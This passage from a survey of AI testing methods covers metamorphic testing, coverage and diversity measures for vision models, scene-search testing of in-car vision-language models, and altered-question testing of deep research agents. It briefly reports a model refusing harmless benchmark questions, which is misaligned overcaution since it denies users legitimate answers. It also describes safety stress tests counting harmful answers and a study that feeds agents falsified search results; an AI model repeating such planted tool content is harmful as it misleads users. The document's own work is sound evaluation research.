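Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 3,091 pairs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet violated 20.8% of the relations, GPT-5.2 violated 26.8%, and DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest rate, 29.4%. Newer models have since replaced them. Rearranging or repeating the premises caused violations in 16% of tests on average, while rewriting the conclusion, for instance by adding "or five times five equals one", caused them in 34%. The models may have relied partly on familiar wording.

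The team reports five false alarms in a sample of 360 violations, or 1.4%, but people checked only the 54 cases that GPT-5.4 had flagged as possibly altered in meaning. The figure would not include any altered problem that GPT-5.4 missed.

### Consistently wrong answers

A violation proves that at least one output is wrong only if correct outputs always satisfy the relation. They do for sines and for logically equivalent problems. Correct translations of similar sentences are only likely to satisfy it, so a person has to check each reported violation before anyone treats it as a failure.

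The absence of a violation proves even less. Cho and colleagues used texts with known answers, so they could count the errors their relations missed. The model's first answer was wrong but the relation held in about 27% of the tests, while another 10% had a wrong first answer and a reported violation. The relations therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong first answers. A model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand its paraphrase in the same way, so the relation still holds.

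This can make a worse system look more robust. Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek Reasoner with one prompt to answer directly and another to reason step by step before answering.

| Prompt | Both answers right | Answers disagree | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49.9% | 20.7% | 29.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |

The model solved more of the original problems with the other prompt than with the direct prompt (72% against 62%), and it was also more often right on both versions of a problem. Its answers disagreed more often, which counts as more violations, mainly because it less often gave the same wrong answer to both versions. Someone who counted only violations would therefore choose the direct prompt, even though it was less accurate.

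The same problem affects regression testing, for which Terragni recommends metamorphic relations. If the same tests produce more violations after an update, developers have reason to investigate, even if some are false alarms. But a drop in violations could mean either that the new version makes fewer errors or that its errors are more consistent.

Testers therefore still need some correct answers. Cho and colleagues suggest using violations to choose which inputs people should label. This saves work, but people who label only those inputs will miss the consistent errors, so they should also label a random sample of the pairs that passed.

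## Vision models and the choice and validity of test images

Software can darken a photograph, add fog or change the colour of a car in it, so a few hundred photographs yield millions of possible tests for a vision model, more than testers could ever run. Testers have to choose which images to use and, when the model gets one wrong, decide whether the image was a valid test. If fog hides a traffic sign completely, a wrong answer isn't evidence of a fault in the model, because a person couldn't read the sign either.

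### Neuron coverage

Code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute, shows programmers where they need more tests. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) looked for an equivalent for neural networks. Code coverage itself didn't help because, in most of the systems they tested, a single randomly picked input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, the units that each turn several input numbers into one output number.

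They count a neuron as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test. For a set of tests T and a network with the set of neurons N,

neuron coverage(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

This example uses an invented network of four neurons. Its input is a two-pixel image with brightness values a and b between 0 and 1. Each neuron outputs the value in the second column, or 0 if that value is negative.

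| Neuron | Value | Image 1 (a = 0.9, b = 0.2) | Image 2 (a = 0.8, b = 0.3) | Image 3 (a = 0.1, b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | a − b | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| N2 | b − a | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| N3 | a + b − 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| N4 | 1 − a − b | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

With a threshold of 0, image 1 activates two of the four neurons, so coverage is 50%. Image 2 activates the same two and adds no coverage. Image 3 activates the other two and brings coverage to 100%. A tester guided by coverage would therefore keep images 1 and 3 and discard image 2. With a threshold of 0.15, all three images together would cover only 75% of the neurons, because N3's activation never exceeds 0.1.

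Pei and colleagues illustrate the benefit of neuron coverage with a network that tells faces from cars. The network might mistake a face with a red nose for a car, and random photographs would rarely reveal this because few show clowns. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so one picture of an ordinary nose and another of a red car would cover the "nose" and "red" neurons without the tester ever trying a face with a red nose.

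Their tool, DeepXplore, needs several networks that do the same job. It starts from an image that they all classify alike, say as a car, and changes the pixels in small steps to increase

Σ F_k(x) − λ₁ F_j(x) + λ₂ f_n(x).

Here F_j(x) is the probability that one randomly chosen network assigns to "car", the sum adds the corresponding probabilities from all the other networks, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The search follows the gradients, so the tester needs white-box access to every network. The search for one image ends when the networks disagree, and this disagreement serves as the test oracle.

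DeepXplore kept its test images realistic by allowing only certain changes, such as making the whole picture lighter or darker, or adding small black patches that look like dirt on a lens. It found thousands of disagreements among 15 networks. One driving network correctly steered left in the original picture but steered right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version. The generated images also reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly picked ones. These results don't show that covering neurons helps to find failures, because the search is also designed to find disagreements directly.

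### Coverage and faults

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues added a reward for neuron coverage to existing algorithms that look for misleading images. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a stronger bias towards particular answers. The main result of an earlier paper is its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

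*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) explains why the analogy between testing code and testing neural networks fails. Code coverage makes sense if inputs that execute the same code tend to succeed or fail together. In a neural network, a change too small for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Most studies that supported coverage had used images altered in this way, called adversarial images, which rarely occur naturally. Studies that used natural images found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of wrong answers.

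The team compared coverage with the diversity of the test images themselves, on four datasets and five networks. They counted faults instead of misclassified images, because many misclassified images may have a single cause. To estimate the number of faults, they grouped misclassified images with similar features and errors, and treated each group as one fault.

The measure that worked best was geometric diversity. VGG-16, a network trained on more than 14 million labelled photographs, converts each image into a list of numbers that describe features such as shapes and colours. These lists form the rows of a matrix V, and the diversity of the set is

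G = det(V Vᵀ),

the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. With two images and two features, this is the squared area of a parallelogram. Images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image is (0.9, 0.1) instead, it points in nearly the same direction as the first, and the diversity drops to 0.01. Two identical images give 0, so the tester has to remove duplicates first.

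Geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of faults, while the coverage criteria correlated with neither faults nor diversity. Geometric diversity also took less computing time than coverage, and testers can calculate it without running the model under test, which matters when each query costs money.

The comparison may be slightly biased towards diversity, because image features helped to define the faults, and a set of images with varied features will tend to fall into more groups. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also measured only how these quantities vary together in existing sets of images. They did not use diversity to select or generate tests, and it may work less well for that purpose than as an indicator.

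### Coverage of the model's answers

Input diversity ignores the model under test, so even a very varied set may contain only images that the model handles easily. In *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage*, Gupta, Saha and Rai (2024) instead measure coverage of the model's co-domain, the set of outputs it could return. Suppose a model has classified one image as a stop sign with 99% confidence. Another image with the same result reveals little, but one that gets 55% for "stop sign" and 40% for "speed limit" shows the model behaving differently. Coverage based on outputs can increase when a tester finds such an image, and measuring it requires no access to the model's neurons.

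Gupta and colleagues built a fuzzer, CoDoFuzz, that uses their criterion to guide how it changes images. On six datasets, it produced more misclassified images, and more images on which the model lacked confidence, than several leading coverage-guided methods. The count of misclassified images is the stronger evidence, because a search guided by the model's output has an advantage at finding unusual confidence levels.

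The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) covers black-box criteria based on inputs as well as outputs and describes a "pressing need" for more of them. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, October 2026) compares seven criteria that all need some information from inside the network. Three count activated neurons or ranges of activation. The other four use only the numbers in the network's last layer to measure how far an image lies from the training images. The simplest of these, latent space class dispersion, measures the distance from the image to the average training image of its class.

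The team combined each criterion with three ways of choosing which image to alter next and tested every combination on four datasets, for 84 set-ups in total. Each run started from correctly classified images, altered them with fog, rain, blur or different lighting for 15,000 rounds, and collected those that the network then misclassified. The criteria differed modestly in their results but much more in running time. Class dispersion took about two hours on average, neuron coverage almost nine times as long, and the slowest criterion more than two days.

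Retraining on the collected images raised accuracy on other altered images by an average of 77.5 percentage points, whichever criterion the team had used. It lowered accuracy on the original test images by only 0.4 points. The gain applies to the kinds of alteration used in training, so it doesn't show that the networks became robust in general.

If seven different ways of guiding the search lead to much the same result, the guidance may hardly matter, and the fog and blur may cause most of the failures. An unguided search would have settled this, but none of the 84 set-ups was one. Vekariya and colleagues also did not include geometric diversity or co-domain coverage. On present evidence, a tester who can only send queries to a model loses little in choosing images, although auditors have other reasons to want access to its internals.

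The way a fuzzer picks its starting images made more difference. TensorFuzz, an early tool, found failures from only 7% of the available images because it kept returning to recent ones. DeepHunter, which favours images it has altered less often, reached 65%. Vekariya and colleagues raised the share to 78% by limiting how often the fuzzer may alter descendants of the same photograph. Counting activated neurons would not have revealed that TensorFuzz found no failures from most of the photographs.

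### Whether a generated image is a fair test

A valid test image must be one that could occur in use, and it must keep its expected answer. A generated image can meet only one of these conditions. If a program bends a handwritten 3 until it looks like an 8, the result is an ordinary digit, but the tester still expects the answer "3". The model's correct answer, "8", would then count as a failure.

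For *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2023), Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella had 220 people and two automatic validators judge images from five generators for three classification tasks. The validators accepted 84% of the images as belonging to the right domain, for instance as recognisable digits. But even valid images did not always keep their expected label. The validators' verdicts matched people's 78% of the time, and the validators did worse on detailed images than on simple ones. A tester who relies on such a validator alone will therefore discard some valid tests and keep some invalid ones.

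Newer generators produce more realistic images. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-editing model to change details that should not affect the network's output. The tester writes a requirement with a precondition and a postcondition, such as "if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the car must not accelerate". SEFAR takes images for which the network satisfies the requirement and edits a detail the precondition does not mention, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. The precondition still holds, so the car must still not accelerate.

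A tree of concepts guides the edits. The top concept, "vehicle in front", divides into type (such as truck or bus) and colour (such as green or blue). SEFAR first replaces the whole vehicle. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then compares each failing image with its original and describes what changed. SEFAR groups similar descriptions, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and tests the most common changes separately. This can reveal causes that nobody put in the tree, as it did with the colour teal.

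For each change, the team edited 100 images ten times. A driving network trained in a simulator broke the rule in 39.7% of tests when the vehicle ahead was changed to green, 11.3% when it was changed to blue and 10.5% when it was changed to a truck. Another network, trained to find big rocks in photographs from Mars rovers, failed in 2.4% of tests with a dust storm and in none with strong winds or glare. On average, 16.3% of all tests revealed a failure.

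These failures count only if the edited images still satisfy the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues report that 93.4% of the images did, but they used other models to check. For the driving images, these were classifiers with an average accuracy of 94.5%. Such classifiers could reject about one image in twenty even if every image were valid, and they would also accept some invalid ones.

The lowest score, 71.4%, came from edits to tree density in scenes where the car should accelerate at a green light. The team inspected samples and decided that the classifiers had been too strict, since the road and the objects around it had not changed. They also mention that the green light was not always clearly visible even in the original image. If the light is not visible, failing to accelerate is hardly an error by the network, even if the edit is faithful.

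Replacing the entire background had the largest effect. The network then failed to accelerate at the green light in nearly two thirds of tests, but it never broke the rule against accelerating behind another vehicle. A network that slows down whenever a picture looks unfamiliar would produce both results. The failures are real, but the cause might be the style of the edited pictures rather than the scenery.

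### Searching for misread scenes inside a car

Testers can avoid editing images by building each one from a description, so that they know the right answers from the start. Sorokin and Friedl (2026) do this in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* with ISU-Test, a tool developed at BMW and the Technical University of Munich. The systems tested receive one camera image of a car's interior and answer questions about it, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt and which way the baby seat faces. The team tested two BMW prototypes, ISU and ISU-Flash, and three general models.

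ISU-Test encodes each scene as 19 features, including the driver's height, weight, expression and shirt colour, the position of a phone, the seat belt, a child seat and the child in it, a suitcase, and the light inside and outside the car. The tool converts all values to numbers between 0 and 1 and rules out contradictions, such as a colour for a suitcase that isn't there. Rendering software then builds the scene from 3D models, stretches the belt over the driver's body and produces the image.

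The search for failures is evolutionary, meaning that it breeds new scenes from earlier ones.

1. It draws a population of scenes at random, renders them and puts the questions to the model.
2. It gives each scene two scores. One is the weighted share of correct answers, which the search tries to lower. The other is the scene's distance from earlier scenes, which it tries to raise.
3. It creates new scenes by crossover, which recombines the features of two scenes, and by mutation, which changes single features. If one scene has a dark exterior and a suitcase, and another has a baby seat, crossover might produce a dark scene with both. If they end up in the same place, the tool has to resolve the conflict.
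4. It replaces any scene that it has already tried with a random one.
5. It keeps a fixed number of the best scenes and returns to step 3 until the testing budget runs out.

In the first score, BMW's experts gave a weight of 0.10 to each of eight safety-related answers, such as those about the belt and the child, and 0.05 to each of four others, such as the driver's gender and expression. A model that gets only the expression and the direction of the baby seat wrong scores 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. The distance between two scenes is the number of categorical features in which they differ, plus the difference in each continuous feature divided by that feature's range. If the belt and the shirt differ, and the suitcase's orientation is 20 in one scene and 80 in the other on a scale from 20 to 140, the distance is 1 + 1 + 60/120 = 2.5.

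The strict oracle counts a scene as a failure if any answer is wrong. The team also reports results for more lenient oracles. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it takes two wrong answers about safety for a scene to fail. The table gives the share of scenes that failed.

| Model | Any error, evolutionary | Any error, random | Score of 0.8 or less, evolutionary | Score of 0.8 or less, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
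| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ISU | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| ISU-Flash | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |

Sorokin and Friedl report that guidance produces a failure rate up to ten times higher than random scenes do. That figure comes from Gemini, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 15.2%. With the strict oracle, Gemini's rate rose only by a factor of 1.6. As in the aircraft tests, guidance helps most when failures are rare. It can't raise the rate for MoonDream2, a small model that got something wrong in every scene.

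Gemini and the BMW prototypes most often got the direction of the baby seat wrong. GPT-5-Chat most often mistook a happy driver for a serious one. Newer general models have since appeared, so the rates now matter less than the comparison between the two searches.

Some of the failures may be due to chance. When the team repeated identical inputs, the answers were consistent more than 90% of the time, and the team took no further precautions against random variation during the search. But one stray answer among twelve is enough to fail the strict oracle, and an evolutionary search will generate new scenes from one that failed by chance as readily as from one that is difficult.

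The team also asked the three general models to describe the scene freely. The oracle compares each description with a reference text that ISU-Test fills in from the scene's features. This works less well because a correct description can use different words from the reference. Sorokin and Friedl list the seat belt's state among the details missing from one description that counted as a failure, although it includes the phrase "buckled into the driver's seat".

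### How different the failures were

A search could get a high failure rate by finding one failing scene and turning the suitcase slightly each time. To check for this, the team used CLIP, a model that converts pictures into lists of numbers, and sorted the failing scenes from all runs into clusters of similar pictures. They then calculated the share of clusters each search reached and used entropy to measure how evenly its failures were spread over the clusters. Entropy is highest when every cluster contains the same number of failures and lowest when one cluster contains them all.

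For the fixed questions, both searches reached nearly all the clusters, and the evolutionary search spread its failures slightly more evenly for four of the five models. For Gemini's free descriptions, the evolutionary search reached 86% of the clusters and random search reached 24%. Part of that gap exists because the evolutionary search found many more failures there, and more failures usually fall into more clusters. The clusters group scenes by appearance, so the number of clusters isn't the number of failure modes. For example, two dark scenes may fall into the same cluster even if the model missed a belt in one and a baby in the other.

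### Rebuilding the scenes in a real car

The team then rebuilt 53 of the rendered scenes in a real vehicle, with three volunteers, a suitcase, real cans and phones, and a doll for the baby. The work took up to six hours. Three people who had not helped develop ISU-Test compared the pictures and, by majority vote, found that all 53 pairs showed the same scene. ISU-Flash then answered each of twelve questions about every image three times, and the team used the most frequent answer.

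In 89% of the comparisons, the model was either right about both the rendered and the real image or wrong about both. This doesn't establish Sorokin and Friedl's conclusion that failures found in simulation largely carry over to the real world, because the 53 scenes were a random mixture of failed and passed tests, and most answers are right in any case. If the model had given 70 wrong answers about the rendered images and none about the real ones, the agreement across the 636 comparisons (12 questions about each of 53 scenes) would also have been 89%, although no failure had recurred. The team doesn't report the share of failures that recurred, which would show how often they carry over.

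The disagreements show where the renderings are misleading. The results differed in only about 2% of cases for features of the driver such as gender and expression. They differed more often for suitcases half hidden behind the front seats and for black belts on black shirts, which are harder to tell apart in a rendering.

To make the images more realistic, the team transferred the look of a real photograph onto them, which raised agreement by 2.6%. They also tried general image generators, including Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1. These produced more photographic pictures but moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera, so the known answers might no longer apply. SEFAR relies on the same kind of tool to leave the rest of the picture unchanged, which is a good reason to have people check its images.

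### Predicting the effect of combined disturbances

Evolutionary search finds combinations of disturbances that a model handles badly, but it doesn't show how well the model copes across all combinations. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) run only the tests with one or two disturbances and predict the results of the rest.

Suppose the disturbances are contrast, scale and blur, each with a severity from 0 (none) to 5. There are 6³ = 216 combinations: one with no disturbance, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. Each test measures the share of images that the model still classifies correctly.

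Disturbances often interact. A lane marking may remain visible in fog and in a blurred picture, but not in a blurred picture taken in fog. If three disturbances acted independently, and the model got 90%, 80% and 70% right with each one alone, it should get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, right with all three. Because multiplication ignores interactions, TestifAI instead trains a random forest, a standard method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the 91 tests with at most two disturbances. The forest learns how pairs interact and uses this to predict the other 125 results.

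Leaving out those 125 tests saves 58% of the model runs. TestifAI also tests the images in batches of 100 and stops once the running results change by less than half a percentage point, which raised the saving to as much as 83%. Stopping early made no difference in the one language task, which asked whether two questions mean the same. With four disturbances, only 171 of the 1,296 combinations involve two or fewer, so leaving out the rest could save a larger share of the runs.

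Arif and colleagues report an error of less than 7% for the average result over a range of conditions, across four image tasks and the language task. Such averages can include the 91 tests that TestifAI ran, which makes prediction look easier than it is. In the hardest case they tried, where all three disturbances have a severity of at least 3 and TestifAI ran no tests, the largest error was 10.9 percentage points. The predictions are accurate enough to show which conditions deserve closer testing, but not to certify a model against a strict limit.

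The method also assumes that pairs of disturbances reveal most of what happens in larger combinations. If a model fails only when three disturbances coincide, tests with one or two won't reveal the failure, and the forest will predict no failure. Arif and colleagues advise testers who suspect such effects to also run some tests with three disturbances, which improved the predictions for combinations of four.

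Combining disturbances makes validity harder to judge, because several mild changes may together make an image unrecognisable. TestifAI can predict the Kernel Inception Distance, an automatic quality score that measures how far a set of altered images has moved from the originals, in the same way as it predicts accuracy. For street scenes, images with scores up to about 0.06 generally looked valid. No such limit worked for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A person could identify only some of the images with the same score, and some images with a worse score were easier to identify than some with a better one.

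## Deep research agents tested with altered questions

A deep research agent is a language model that looks up its answers on the web. It splits a question into subquestions, searches for each, reads some of the pages, decides what to look up next, and finally composes an answer from what it has found. An altered question may lead to an error at any of these steps, whereas a vision model processes an altered photograph only once. If the agent misreads the question at the start, all its later searches may be about the wrong thing.

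Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EMBERS*, collected 1,932 runs of three deep research agents: the proprietary industrial system DeepDiver and the open-source WebSailor and WebExplorer. They randomly selected 384 runs with wrong answers and looked in each for the earliest error that the agent never corrected.

In 252 runs (65.6%), the agent made a mistake in forming its subquestions. One question was about the number of female athletes at an Olympics connected with the main cauldron of the 1984 Los Angeles Games. The correct Games were in 1932, but the agent looked for Games held after 1984. In another 93 runs (24.2%), the agent went wrong during the search. For example, an agent kept finding pages about two of the actor Brendan Fraser's sons and missed his third child. In the remaining 39 runs (10.2%), the agent had the facts but used them incorrectly. For example, an agent asked to add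 the years of John Lennon's birth and death might add up their digits instead.

The earliest visible error may not have caused the wrong answer. To establish that it did, the team would have had to correct that step and let the agent continue. Two researchers also split most of the runs between them, so only one person classified each of those runs.

### Nine kinds of alteration

The team turned these errors into nine kinds of alteration. Their testing tool, also called EMBERS, applies them either to the user's question or to one of the agent's own searches.

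| Alteration | Applied to | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading wording | Question | A date or reference becomes easier to misread |
| Obscure description | Question | An indirect description replaces a name |
| Missing context | Question | A qualifier becomes less explicit |
| Distraction | Question | True but irrelevant background appears |
| Extra operation | Question | The agent has to count, sort or add on the way to the same answer |
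| Popular topic | Search | A better-known neighbouring topic appears |
| Unrelated words | Search | Irrelevant terms appear |
| Spoken language | Search | "Where did they shoot the Peacemaker show?" replaces "Peacemaker TV series filming location" |
| Translation | Search | Languages mix, or a name appears in a non-standard translation |

No alteration covers web pages that the agent's browsing tool cannot read, although these accounted for nearly half of the search errors.

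In an invented example, a test starts with the question "In which country was the author of the novel that won the 2022 Booker Prize born?" The answer is Sri Lanka, the birthplace of Shehan Karunatilaka, who won with *The Seven Moons of Maali Almeida*.

1. EMBERS runs the question three times and keeps it only if the agent answers correctly every time. WebSailor, running on its own model, passed this check on 775 of 4,109 questions.
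2. It chooses between the question and the searches with equal probability, then picks a suitable alteration at random. Here it picks the obscure description.
3. A language model writes the new version: "In which country was the author of the Booker-winning novel about a dead war photographer born?" It searches the web to confirm that the description fits this novel and no other Booker winner. "The novel about a photographer" would be invalid, because it fits many books.
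4. The agent answers the new question from the beginning. If EMBERS had altered a search instead, it would have kept the run up to that point, replaced the search and let the agent continue.
5. Another language model call compares the agent's answer with "Sri Lanka". Any other country counts as a failure.
6. If the answer is right, EMBERS may keep the new question and alter it again.

In the last step, EMBERS uses the length of the run as a sign of difficulty, since wrong runs averaged 19.9 steps and right ones 15.2. It keeps a question only if the run was longer than any earlier one with the same starting question and the same kind of alteration. The weight it gives each kept question in the next draw is

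P = e^(−0.3 × (g + s/2)),

where g is the number of alterations since the original and s is the number of times EMBERS has already chosen it. A question three alterations away from the original that EMBERS has chosen twice has a weight of e^(−1.2), or 0.30, compared with 1 for a fresh one. This limits how far questions drift from their original meaning. The whole scheme for keeping and choosing questions contributed little, however. Without it, EMBERS found only 4.6% fewer failures.

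The five alterations to questions require only a way to send queries. For the four alterations to searches, the tester must also be able to read the record of a run, change it partway through and restart the agent from there. This resembles ASTAA's interception of messages between robot components, and neither method requires access to a model's weights. Li and colleagues had records of DeepDiver's runs but could not resume them, so they excluded DeepDiver from these tests. A customer of a closed research service would have a similar problem.

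### More failures and more tests

The team combined two agent frameworks, two models and four sets of questions into 16 settings and tested each for 24 hours. EMBERS reported 8,340 failures, 3.21 times as many as DR-Arena, the better of two rival methods. DR-Arena builds new research tasks from live web pages. The other, RobustAlpacaEval, only paraphrases questions. Two people then rated 384 tests from each method without knowing which method had produced them.

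| | EMBERS | DR-Arena | RobustAlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures reported | 8,340 | about 2,600 | about 1,060 |
| New version asks for the same thing | 93% | 28% | 99% |
| New version keeps the information needed | 89% | 66% | 99% |
| Automatic verdict is correct | 88% | 59% | 89% |

EMBERS found 3.21 times as many failures as DR-Arena, but it also ran 3.11 times as many tests in the same time, so the share of tests that failed was almost equal. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well EMBERS chooses its alterations. DR-Arena is also a poor baseline because most of its tests asked for something different from the original question, yet the judge still compared the answers with the original solution. The comparison with paraphrases is more informative. EMBERS found 7.87 times as many failures in 4.45 times as many tests, so its tests failed about 1.8 times as often.

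Some of that advantage may come from invalid tests. Missing context led to failures most often, in 66% of tests, followed by obscure descriptions in 55%, while unrelated words did so least often, in 21%. But the team found that 63% of EMBERS's invalid tests had lost a clue that the agent needed, a particular risk when context is removed or descriptions are made obscure. In one, the year and score in a question about the Eurovision Song Contest had become too vague for anyone to identify the countries. Another 32% added a requirement, such as finding the sum of the digits in a former vice president's age at death.

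The web search in step 3 is supposed to prevent such mistakes. When the team switched it off in four settings, EMBERS ran a third fewer tests, but the share that failed rose from 37% to 40%. This rise is consistent with more of the tests being invalid, though the team did not have people rate them.

### Language models as judges

EMBERS uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as its test oracle, and human raters found that 12% of its verdicts were wrong. The errors fell about equally on passes and failures, so the total number of failures may be nearly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. In one setting, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 502 of 1,233 tests as failures. If the error rate was 12% for both passes and failures, about 60 of those failures should have been passes and about 88 of the 731 passes should have been failures. The true total would then be about 530 failures, but nearly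 one in eight of the reported failures would be a false alarm.

A reported failure is informative only if the test was valid and the verdict was correct. If invalid tests and wrong verdicts occurred independently, about 78% of the tests (0.89 × 0.88) would have neither problem. The share is probably lower among reported failures, because an agent is more likely to answer wrongly when the question has lost a vital clue. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the alterations, so it could misunderstand a question in the same way twice.

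A second language model is not a dependable check. GPT-6 rated the same tests, and its totals for EMBERS were close to the human ones. But for DR-Arena, it rated 33% of the new versions as keeping the necessary information, compared with 66% for human raters.

Language-model judges do better when there is less to interpret. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, used a language model only to decide whether an answer repeated a particular false statement. In questions answered by web search, it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 98.5% of 200 cases. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote questions with short, objective answers and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the responses. They then had Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, review the responses marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them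 as possibly right. Because the review covered only responses marked wrong, it could not have found wrong ones that the judge had accepted.

### The same question asked again

A research agent can answer a question correctly on one run and fail on the next, even when the wording is unchanged. On one set of questions, WebSailor got 18.34% right on a single try but only about 6% right on all three tries. Li and colleagues attribute these figures to FRAMES-ZH, a set of 230 Chinese questions, but their tables give a three-run score of 60.43% for that set. The figures fit BrowseComp-ZH, a harder set on which WebSailor got 19 of 289 questions right every time.

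If each question had the same 18.34% chance of a right answer, the agent would answer only 0.6% of them correctly three times in a row (0.1834³). If chance played no part, the three-run score would equal the single-run score of 18.34%. The actual score is between these two, so the agent answers some questions reliably, but nearly two thirds of its successes on a single try are not repeated across all three runs.

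This variation also affects the count of failures, because EMBERS ran each altered question only once. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 80% of the time. The question has a 51% chance of passing the initial check (0.8³), and the agent will then fail the altered version 20% of the time even if the alteration has no effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that chance may have affected their counts. They could have estimated its effect by running the unaltered questions a fourth time, then subtracted that failure rate from the rate on the altered questions.

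Repeated runs matter most when failures are rare. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested four older or smaller models on about 90 safety and security prompts. Each model answered every prompt three times, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then up to 100 times. All four models failed at least once on more prompts in the longer series. Some failures occurred at a temperature of 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next word.

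The longer series was almost certain to expose more prompts that can fail, since three runs will usually miss a rare failure. Repeating the prompts mainly helps to identify those that fail occasionally. It doesn't change the expected average failure rate across all of them.

The comparison between models also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater estimates 5,361 harmful answers per 100,000 requests for Google's small Gemma model and 1,262 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Counting every answer that should have been a refusal raises the ratio to 11 to 1. If gibberish also counts, the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1, because GPT-OSS-20B produced more gibberish than Gemma. These figures apply to requests like the ones in the test, so they don't predict the number of incidents in ordinary use.

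Consistency is harder to define for long reports. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity task ten times. They compared pairs of reports by Jaccard similarity, the number of items found in both reports divided by the number found in at least one. For named entities such as companies and hacker groups, the median was 0.12. A typical report named 162 entities, so two reports shared about 35. For cited web addresses, the median was just over 0.01, or about two shared sources out of 79 in each report. One task can't show how the agent behaves in general. Two reports with different sources may also both be correct, so a tester can't treat every difference between reports as a failure.

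Run-to-run variation also limits regression testing. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues based on 500 programming tasks. Detecting an improvement of two percentage points took about nine runs of the whole set, and detecting one point took about 36, four times as many.

### Easy questions answered every time

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures consistency separately from accuracy. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

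Kelly and colleagues combine consistency with accuracy. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times without tools. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is

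C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score for a family is the product of this figure over its four questions.

A single wrong answer lowers the family score sharply. If a model answers three questions correctly every time and the fourth correctly five times out of six, its accuracy on the family is 96%. But its family score is only 33%, because C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15.

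The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and their average family score was 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on single tries and 29.4 points behind on family scores, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

Random slips explain only part of the shortfall. If each answer from the five best models had an independent 97% chance of being right, they would get all 16 answers in a family right about 60% of the time. They did much better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

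Kelly and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because these models solve nearly every family at least once. This standard is lenient, since one right answer to any of a family's four questions is enough. A model could meet it and still have a weakness, such as miscounting the mugs in one picture on every run.

The scores also don't measure how well the agents perform in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that had caused at least one model to fail during development. There is also no human score to compare with the 86%. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they weren't given the variants or asked any question more than once. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 answers right in only 21% of families.

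Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with symbols and arithmetic. When the team reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. About 73% of all wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which longer reasoning does little to correct.

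### Corrupted tool results

Agents can also fail because a tool gives them false information. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models by changing what their tools returned. For a question about the German chancellor, for example, they rewrote the search results to name a former chancellor, Olaf Scholz. They counted how often the false content appeared in the final answer, first for all questions and then only for those the model had answered correctly without a tool.

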